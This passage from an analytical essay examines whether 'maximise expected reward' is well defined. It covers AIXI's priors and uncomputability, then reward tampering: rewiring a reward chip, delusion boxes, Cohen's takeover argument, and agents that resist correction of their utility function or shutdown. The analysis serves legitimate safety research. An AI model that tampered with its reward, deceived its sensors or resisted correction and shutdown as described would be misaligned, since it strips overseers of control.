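Even with modest rewards, expected reward may depend on how one interprets the model. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing perceptions, for instance because they get stuck in an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to include them. Its probabilities for the next perception may then add up to, say, 0.9 rather than 1.

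Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings of the missing 0.1. It may be the chance that the interaction ends, which researchers often call the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Or it may represent ignorance, because some hypotheses have failed to predict anything and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. In that case, they value a policy by its expected reward when the missing probability is distributed in the worst way for that policy.

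In an example they call "perilous", an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The cautious action earns 1. The risky action earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always acting cautiously is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives its t-th reward only if it survives t times, which has probability 1/2ᵗ. If death brings no further reward, the risky policy is worth

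2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

A common alternative, Solomonoff normalisation, ignores hypotheses that stop predicting and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This amounts to assuming that the agent survives each step, which makes the risky policy worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, the lowest in the example, so the risky policy is worth 4/3.

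| Reading of the missing probability | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no reward afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Conditioned on survival | 1 | 2 |

The cautious policy is better in the top row and worse in the other two. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the ignorance reading would match the death reading.

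Under Hutter's original formula for AIXI, the risky policy has yet another value, 0, because the formula counts only rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can lead to odd choices. If one action earns 1 and ends the world, while another earns 0.01 and lets the world continue forever with no further reward, the original AIXI chooses the second.

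The zero point of the reward scale matters too. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a world that never ends. But in the perilous world, where death has value 0, it gives the cautious policy a value of −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the policy that will kill it. If a system can break down or be switched off, its designer therefore has to choose a value for that ending as well as a reward for each step.

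### Definite, but impossible to compute

The complaint that expected reward is not well defined can mean four things. The value may not exist, as in de Blanc's theorem. It may exist, but no program can compute it or find the policy that maximises it. It may exist only relative to a prior, so a different prior would make a different policy optimal. Or it may come from a model that leaves out the true world. Bounded, discounted rewards ensure the value exists once the designer has settled what happens at the end, but the other three problems remain.

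Computing an optimal policy is easy only in the simplest models. For a known MDP with at most K states, K actions and K time steps, it takes on the order of K⁴ operations (*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, 2026). POMDPs are much harder, because the best action can depend on the whole history. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that if a POMDP has no time limit, no algorithm can always tell whether some policy achieves more than a given value, even with discounting.

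Discounting makes it possible to find a nearly optimal policy. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it. Leike and Hutter prove that near-optimal policies are computable whenever the environment is known, computable and certain not to end. The computation may still take too long to be practical.

AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could work out AIXI's choices. Another program could then simulate it and run a world that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent makes those choices, and 1 per step forever once it does anything else. In that world, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the world is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has fitted all the evidence, so the expected reward from deviating would be at least that world's prior weight, which is above zero. AIXI would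 have to deviate from its own choices, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter found a near-optimal version of AIXI that a program can approach in the limit. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that even a near-optimal AIXI is uncomputable for some choices of prior.

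A designer therefore usually can't check whether an objective is safe to maximise by computing the best policy and looking at what it does.

### Almost any behaviour is best under some prior

AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. This choice matters little for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. It can matter far more for an agent that acts, because the agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of language can determine almost everything such an agent does, even when all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

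For any computable policy, such as dusting the same shelf for ever, there is a "dogmatic" prior that favours following it. This prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward for ever once it deviates. Suppose the prior gives this world a probability of about 95%. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, the agent then expects at most about 0.05 from deviating. If dusting the shelf is worth 0.1, the agent keeps dusting, even if cleaning the whole house would in fact be worth 0.5. Since it never deviates, it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that deviating ends all reward.

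If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy, some prior of this kind makes it the only optimal one, and another prior makes all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of language. They agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but they know of no criterion that picks out a natural one.

Making the agent explore more reduces the prior's influence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that, to eventually do well on average in every computable environment, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where the best remaining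 policy is easy to learn but yields almost no reward.

This problem applies to real systems. Few have an explicit prior over programs, but their expectations still depend on their design and the data they have seen. An MDP has only one set of probabilities, so "the policy with the highest expected reward" is unambiguous. Outside an MDP, the expectation can be calculated from the agent's beliefs or the designer's. If a designer shows that an objective is safe to maximise under her own beliefs, it may still be unsafe for an agent with different beliefs to maximise.

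### A model that leaves out the true world

AIXI considers every computable environment, but a world that contains AIXI is not computable, so AIXI has no accurate hypothesis about such a world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. In a very simple world where each reward copies the agent's last action, the probability that the agent's model assigns to the rewards it actually receives falls towards zero for some sequences of actions.

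The proof relies on actions chosen to confuse the model, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them. Solomonoff normalisation fixes the problem in worlds without randomness. A more thorough repair gives the agent's hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", a theoretical device that lets the agent consider worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

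A real system is computable, so it does not have AIXI's difficulty. But its model is much smaller than the world, which includes the computer it runs on, so the model will leave things out. Suppose every hypothesis available to a cleaning robot says that floors are level. The robot compares a route across the landing, worth 0.6 per step, with a longer route, worth 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the values are 60 and 50, so it correctly computes that the landing is better, takes that route and falls down the stairs. Updating by Bayes' rule could not have prevented this, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An agent that assumed the worst of the same hypotheses would also have fallen. The robot fell even though the rewards were bounded and both expected values were definite.

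## Reward as a physical signal that the agent can affect

A robot's model of the house may leave out the chip that computes its reward. If the model includes the chip, it may also include ways to change what the chip sends. Ngo's first argument against safe objective functions is about such cases. He argued that if some actions let an agent control its reward channel, taking control will practically always earn the most reward, even if the designer penalises the steps towards it.

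The textbook model rules out such cases by placing the reward computation beyond the agent's control. But every real robot is what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an embedded agent, a physical system inside its environment, with parts that can change like those of any other object.

### What tampering is worth

The cleaning robot earns 0.5 per step for honest work. Suppose it could also open its casing and rewire the chip to send 1 at every step, whether or not it cleans. The job takes five steps, and the designer has set a penalty of 10 for each of them. The value of tampering is then

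−10 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) + γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Value of honest work | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | −35 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 945 |

The two values are equal when γ is about 0.991, which corresponds to an expected run of about 108 steps. If the robot's expected run is longer, tampering has the higher value.

More generally, suppose honest work pays h per step, the rewired chip pays m, and the designer subtracts c for each of k steps. Tampering is better when

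γᵏ(m + c) > h + c

If m is larger than h, then for any penalty, tampering is worth more than honest work when γ is close enough to 1. But for any fixed γ below 1, a large enough penalty makes tampering worth less. With γ at 0.999, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 per step lowers the value of tampering to 496, just below the 500 for honest work. A designer who relies on such a penalty also has to limit the reward the chip can send. If the rewired chip could send 2 instead of 1, tampering would be worth about 1,491 even with the larger penalty.

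In the table, tampering always works and nobody undoes it. Suppose instead that tampering may fail after the five penalised steps, with γ at 0.999 and a penalty of 10. If the robot goes back to cleaning after a failure, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 11%. If the owner switches the robot off after a failure, and being off is worth 0, the chance has to be above about 55%.

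In some situations tampering is better than honest work at every discount factor γ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) considers an agent that can, in every state, take an action that immediately produces the highest possible reward, 1. Honest actions earn at most r on average, where r < 1. An agent that always tampers gets 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could get. If it does one step of honest work first, it gets at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) later, so it loses at least 1 − r. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always tampering gets 10 and starting with honest work gets at most 9.5. A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward is in this position, because it can give itself full marks whatever it answers.

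Ngo's "practically always" is therefore right for an agent that plans far ahead or can tamper easily, but not for every agent. The agent must know of a way to reach the channel, and controlling it must yield more reward than doing the task as intended. Everitt and colleagues mention the exception of a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. They add that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, as a robot does when it learns on the job. A program that can only make chess moves may have no way to reach the channel, but a simple interface does not rule out tampering. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

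The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses actions for the reward signal they bring, which a trained system may not do.

### Changing the function or deceiving it

Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward is

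θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

Each θ is either 1 or −1. Both start with the wrong value, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip a value itself by stepping on another tile. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both values to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

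Everitt and colleagues call this an MDP with a modifiable reward function. The intended function stays fixed, while the implemented one can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on the state and the agent's action. These changes include the user's corrections and the agent's interference. To tell them apart, the designer has to state the conditions under which she expects the implemented function to match the intended one. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not avoid the user or step on the tiles that hold the settings. An ordinary MDP contains no such conditions, so the tiles are places that affect later rewards, and nothing the agent does to them counts as tampering.

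To work out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. These show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path does not prove that the agent has a reason, because the effect along it may be zero. In the grid, the designer wants the agent to use the path that runs from its action to the positions of the objects and then to the reward. Another path runs from the action to the reward function and then to the reward.

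An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. This kind of tampering is harder to check for because people can test a reward function's code on any input, but the relation between real diamonds and what the camera shows depends on the world.

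### Judging the future by the present function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to remove the incentive to change the reward function in his Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. If R_t is the reward function that the agent will have at step t, and s_t is the state at that step, a standard agent adds up R_t(s_t) over future steps. At step k, Schmidhuber's agent instead adds up R_k(s_t), so it scores every future state with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

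Suppose the cleaning robot works this way, with γ at 0.999, and its present function gives 0 for a step without cleaning. The five penalised steps still lower the total by about 50. If the robot predicts that it will have no reason to clean after rewiring the chip, the present function will score the rest of its future as 0, so tampering is worth about −50, compared with 500 for cleaning. If the robot instead ignores the effect of the change on its own behaviour and assumes that it will go on cleaning, tampering is worth about 448, which is still less than 500.

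Both robots leave the chip alone, but they treat a correction by their owner differently. An agent that predicts how a new function will change its behaviour has a reason to keep the old one. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the effect has no reason to seek or prevent a change. It does not avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it then gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. They cite analyses suggesting that the training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if no one chooses deliberately. Of two standard algorithms, some versions of SARSA may produce agents that consider the effect, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore it.

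These results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, an agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state and not on the function's own settings. For the agent that predicts its future behaviour, the function must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

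Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to learn the intended reward function, using what the user does as evidence. In the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could include forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the relation from data. Another kind of agent works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function.

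An agent that judges the future by its present reward function can still feed that function false inputs. If the robot's reward program scores the readings of a dirt sensor, and the robot covers the sensor so that it always reads "clean", the present program gives every future step the maximum reward. Judging the future by the present function also does not improve a function that was wrong to begin with.

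### Why no observation favours the intended goal

An agent might also come to tamper with its reward just by learning what produces it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so under certain assumptions. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

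The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to form hypotheses about what determines its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit everything that has happened so far. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. No test could refute the second in favour of the first, because the number always reaches the agent through the camera. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and, as Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that".

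This is correct about observations, but whether an agent would act on the conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in the interview and in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

He first assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to learn early on what earns points in each game. Alex Turner and others object that a system trained with rewards is not necessarily trying to get them. The video game example does not fully answer this objection, because a player sees its score, while a trained policy may not see its reward. The assumption is therefore much more plausible for an agent that observes its reward and keeps learning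 from it than for one that does not.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running tests when the information is worth it. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that does not do this. He also notes that developers often keep a trained system close to a policy that imitates people, which could unintentionally make the assumption fail. He expects this practice to become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally outperforms people.

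The agent also must not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen agrees that a chess program probably would have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records wins. He thinks the difference in simplicity would be small for an agent that works in the real world and already has to model cameras and computers.

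The argument also assumes that the agent gives up little reward by testing the hypotheses. How little depends on the agent's initial bias. Suppose the cleaning robot has a prior like AIXI's, and the hypothesis that it can control its signal takes 20 more bits to write down than the intended one. The control hypothesis then starts with about a millionth of the intended one's weight. With γ at 0.999, control would add at most 500 to the value of honest work, so the possibility of control is worth about 0.0005, or a thousandth of what the robot earns in one step of cleaning. A test is not worth running if the robot has to give up more reward than that.

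Designers could try to make both assumptions fail. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent examples of a covered camera during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that if people did this with a button, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That hypothesis also fits the data but is more complicated, and he said he would like others to study whether enough of these complications could make an agent disregard it. Designers can also make the agent short-sighted. If it cares only about its next five rewards, losing one of them to a test means losing a fifth of everything it cares about.

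If an agent does run the test, it has a reason both to take control of the signal and to keep that control. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. It glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. An interviewer suggested to Cohen that an agent could more easily change a line of its own code than take over the world. Cohen answered that changing the code would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down.

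He also argues that the agent would never stop trying to make itself more secure. With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.999, reducing the risk of losing everything from one in a million to one in ten million adds only about 0.0009 to the agent's expected reward. But if using more energy doesn't reduce the agent's reward, it will use more for any gain, however small. The designer can't solve this by penalising energy use once the agent controls its reward signal, because the penalties no longer affect the reward it receives.

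The last two assumptions are about power. Cohen assumes that if nobody can find a theoretical argument that an achievement is impossible, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action. But failing to prove that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is possible, and one interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Designers can also restrict what the agent can do. Cohen has proposed a short-sighted agent that stays in a sealed box with its human operator until the episode ends. Tripwires end the episode early if the seal is at risk.

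Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. This is almost true by definition, since he calls an AI dangerously advanced only if it could take over the world. It is less certain that anyone will build such an agent, or that it will face only weaker opponents. Other AI systems could guard it, but Cohen thinks it would offer them the maximum reward for ever in exchange for not interfering, and that they would accept. This assumes that the guards are also trying to maximise a reward signal, and guards with some other goal might refuse.

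Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers would violate at least one of the assumptions, and he calls his figures deliberately optimistic. The 10% figure seems too low, because many of the assumptions depend on choices that designers already make for other reasons, such as keeping systems close to human behaviour. The argument is much stronger as a description of agents that observe their reward, keep learning from it and plan far ahead.

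Current-reward-function optimisation would not help such an agent. Cohen's essay argues that it would still gain power to receive whatever observations its function scores most highly. He also considers the incentive to change the function largely imaginary, because an agent that already knows its reward function does not need to model it and so would not see it as something its actions could alter. This is true of an agent whose model leaves the function out, but a detailed enough model of the house would include the robot's own chip.

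### Putting the channel inside the model

A defender of the formal model could reply that "maximise expected reward" is still well defined. The designer can include the chip, the wires and the sensor in the state, and define the reward as the number in a particular memory cell. The result is another MDP, which has an optimal policy if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

This reply is correct, but it does not make the objective safe. With γ at 0.999, the best policy for the robot that can rewire its chip is to rewire it. The designer also has to choose which quantity in the enlarged model counts as the reward. Ngo's distinction between message, code and channel helps separate the candidates. For the cleaning robot, the message is what the number is supposed to convey, which is how clean the floor is. The code is the program that turns sensor readings into a number, and the channel is the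 physical route by which the number arrives.

| What the robot maximises | Does rewiring the chip raise it? | Does covering the dirt sensor raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The number that arrives through the channel | Yes | Yes |
| The output of the present code | No | Yes |
| What the message is about: a clean floor | No | No |

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes a similar distinction mathematically. A person with utility function u sees the state s and sends the reward u(s). The agent receives d(u(s)), where d represents whatever the agent has done to the signal. Suppose a chess judge sends 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives those same numbers if it leaves the signal alone, but it might receive 1 for both results if it alters its sensor. Maximising u(s) and maximising d(u(s)) are different objectives, and each is well defined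 once u and d are given. An agent that sees only d(u(s)) can't calculate u(s) without knowing something about d.

Even "the output of the code" is ambiguous if the agent can change its code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a chess agent that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They consider three ways for an agent to value this action and prove that the three lead to different behaviour in the same world.

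A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Its optimal choice is therefore to replace its current function with one that always gives the highest possible value, even if it then performs its original task badly.

An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that it will keep its present policy, much like the agent in the grid that ignores how a new function will change its behaviour. It therefore expects to gain or lose nothing by modifying itself. This indifference lets a user correct the agent, but it also gives the agent no reason to protect itself, so it may damage its own program by accident.

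A realistic agent scores the future with its present function and correctly predicts how it would act if that function were changed. Because it would win fewer games after the change, it leaves the function alone. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent will not modify itself if it makes changes only when they strictly increase value. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. But they warn that a realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in the function. Their proof does not cover an agent that tampers with the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

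These differences arise because the agent's policy is now part of the world. If an action can replace the policy, "following the policy" may mean that the original policy makes every later choice, or that it makes only the first choice and whatever replaces it makes the rest. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deeper form of the problem. An agent outside its environment can treat the environment as a function that takes an action and returns a result. An embedded agent has no such function to work with, because the world also determines the agent's own behaviour.

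A designer can settle these questions by choosing a definition. If the cleaning robot scores the future with its present code, the chip is protected, but the code still receives only the sensor's reading. To reward a clean floor instead, the designer would have to write a function of the floor's actual state, and the robot would have to infer that state from what it senses.

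## What the reward function takes as its input

A reward function that rewards a robot for clean floors needs some description of the floor as its input. The designer could give it the robot's observations (such as camera images), the actual state of the house, or the robot's beliefs about the house.

### What the agent sees

Observations are the easiest choice, because a program actually receives them. But *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) explains why they are a poor basis for reward even if the agent never tampers with its camera. In the post's thought experiment, the designer has a magical function that takes a single image and returns the rating a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even this function can't sensibly rate a black image, which might come from a robot in a cupboard or from a house without power. Nor can it sensibly rate an image of people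 dying, which might show a real disaster or be a skilful forgery.

The designer therefore has to think about what the agent could do to make highly rated images appear. A comment on the post describes an agent that should gather the blue blocks in a room and earns reward for seeing blue. This reward may work well if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. So the same reward function can be good in one environment and bad in another. The problem disappears if every observation shows the complete state, and it may shrink if the function takes very long sequences of images as its input.

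*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents with full control over what they observe. Every observation first passes through a "delusion box". If the world sends e, the agent receives d(e), where d is a program that the agent chooses at every step. At first, d leaves observations unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents modelled on AIXI. The one that maximises reward sets the box to show a reward of 1, the highest possible. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r its average reward without the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

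P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this happens once the agent is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Another agent has a goal that depends on its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and faked success takes one, the agent does this once P exceeds 1/512. An agent that values correct predictions has the box show something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It values observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and observations it chose itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent would also be of little use to a designer who wants a practical task done, such as cleaning a house.

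The reward-maximising agent can fake its reward without altering its other observations, so it can still tell what is happening around it. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program. Since the agent's reward is fixed at 1, it can lose reward only if its program is changed, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact.

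### The state of the world

A reward function that took the state of the world as its input would give the agent no reason to use the box, but no program receives that state. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people therefore probably can't build an agent with a fixed, hand-written utility function for a complex real-world goal. He thinks this applies even to an agent that only makes as many paperclips as possible.

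The paperclip function has a simple output, the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that the agent can affect, but its input is hard to specify. If the function takes the agent's observations as input, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the agent's sensors, and the function could stop working if the agent got a new camera. Paperclips would also count only while the agent observed them, so the agent would spend its time watching the paperclips it had instead of making more.

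If the function instead takes the agent's estimate of the world as its input, paperclips out of sight still count. But the designers would have to know in advance how a system far more capable than they are will represent paperclips. They would also have to keep the function working each time the agent learned something that changed the representation. Millidge concludes that agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples, much as neural networks learn to recognise objects.

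Millidge admits he can't prove this and that it doesn't apply to chess or Go, where the rules define what a state is and a programmer can write "win the game" as a function of the board. The staring problem is also less general than it looks. A function of the whole history of observations could take into account paperclips the agent saw earlier, although it would have to contain something like a model of the world. Designers might also write a fixed rule for finding paperclips in whatever model the agent ends up with. And a learned utility function becomes fixed once training stops, so Millidge's argument is mainly about what people can write by hand.

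He also hopes that an agent that pushes a learned utility function far beyond its training examples will act incoherently instead of pursuing some strange goal. This seems too optimistic, because an agent can plan well even for a badly broken utility function. If the function came to depend only on camera readings, for example, the agent could pursue those readings as consistently as AIXI pursues reward.

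### The agent's own model

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a fixed rule of this kind. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the hidden states in the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of observations and actions, z is one possible history of hidden states, and P(z | h) is the model's probability for z given h. Hibbard compares this with how he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from what he believes about them.

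In Hibbard's main example, the world has three on-off variables and the agent sees two of them. It gets a reward of 1 at each step if it correctly guesses the third, which always equals the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. An agent that keeps watching can therefore guess right every time. The agent can also replace its observations with anything it likes, but then it has to work out the variables from memory. Memory becomes unreliable because the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at each step, so the chance of no departure in 100 steps is about 37%. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model won't fake its observations, because doing so would make its guesses worse. By the same reasoning, a robot whose reward depended on the state of the floor in its model would have a reason to keep its dirt sensor uncovered.

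The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so she cannot refer directly to a variable in the agent's model. Hibbard's function instead contains a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. For an agent in the physical world, the description could include text, images or sounds, and the function might give 1 when a particular man is healthy. But the description may fit nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard assumes that recognition algorithms can do the matching, which leaves much of Millidge's problem unsolved.

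The protection also depends on the world being unpredictable. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations and has no reason to keep its sensors clear. The protection also requires the agent's model to be accurate. Hibbard's short defence of the idea, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

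Even with an accurate model, it matters which part of the model the reward function takes as its input. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the input is the reward reported by the agent's own sensor, the agent will have an incentive to fix the sensor's output at 1. An agent that is still learning which utility function is correct can also steer the evidence towards one that is easy to satisfy.

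### When the model changes

A common example of a goal about the world is to make as much diamond as possible. At first, the agent's model contains atoms, and "diamond" means carbon atoms in a lattice, each bonded to four others. Later the agent adopts a quantum model whose basic objects are fields. Nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon atom", so the utility function has no input. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His own example is an agent that keeps a region at a given temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms.

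Physicists who learned quantum mechanics could still recognise diamonds, so a good translation probably exists in this case. The agent needs a rule for finding it. De Blanc's rule uses a function φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) × U_old(s₀)

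To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second function that maps old states to new ones. He adjusts both functions so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its new state into the old model, predicts what an action will do there, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations.

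He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a φ that matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

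Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The same φ gives the second cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Whether the middle cell should count for half depends on why the designer wanted the agent in the second cell, and φ doesn't include that reason. Similarly, an agent might have to decide whether a lattice made of a rare isotope of carbon counts as diamond. The isotope may matter a great deal to a designer building a precise instrument, but not to one who wants jewellery.

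De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and large models would need too much computation. Defining utility on observations would avoid the crisis, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this option because designers care about the world itself.

### What people's values refer to

The designer also has a model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent variables in this sense. People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, a woman may want her grandchildren to flourish after her death, when she can no longer estimate how they are doing.

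Wentworth's main illustration is an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. He ranks those worlds low if the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise he doesn't notice the genocide, so the AI may learn that he prefers worlds where genocides stay out of the news. Asking him to rank the AI's possible actions instead does not help much, because he can't predict all of their effects, and some effects may not fit into his model of the world.

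Some latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for him. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly because the model is wrong, but the things he cares about may not be defined in a better model.

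Some concepts fall between trees and ghosts because they have several possible counterparts. Suppose a homeowner in the nineteenth century wanted a robot to rid her house of miasma, the bad air that many people then blamed for disease. A modern robot could remove either the smells or the germs. Removing the smells fits her words better, but if she wanted clean air so that her children would stay healthy, she would probably choose removing the germs once she understood the difference. The robot therefore needs to know both what her concepts are and how she would want to revise them.

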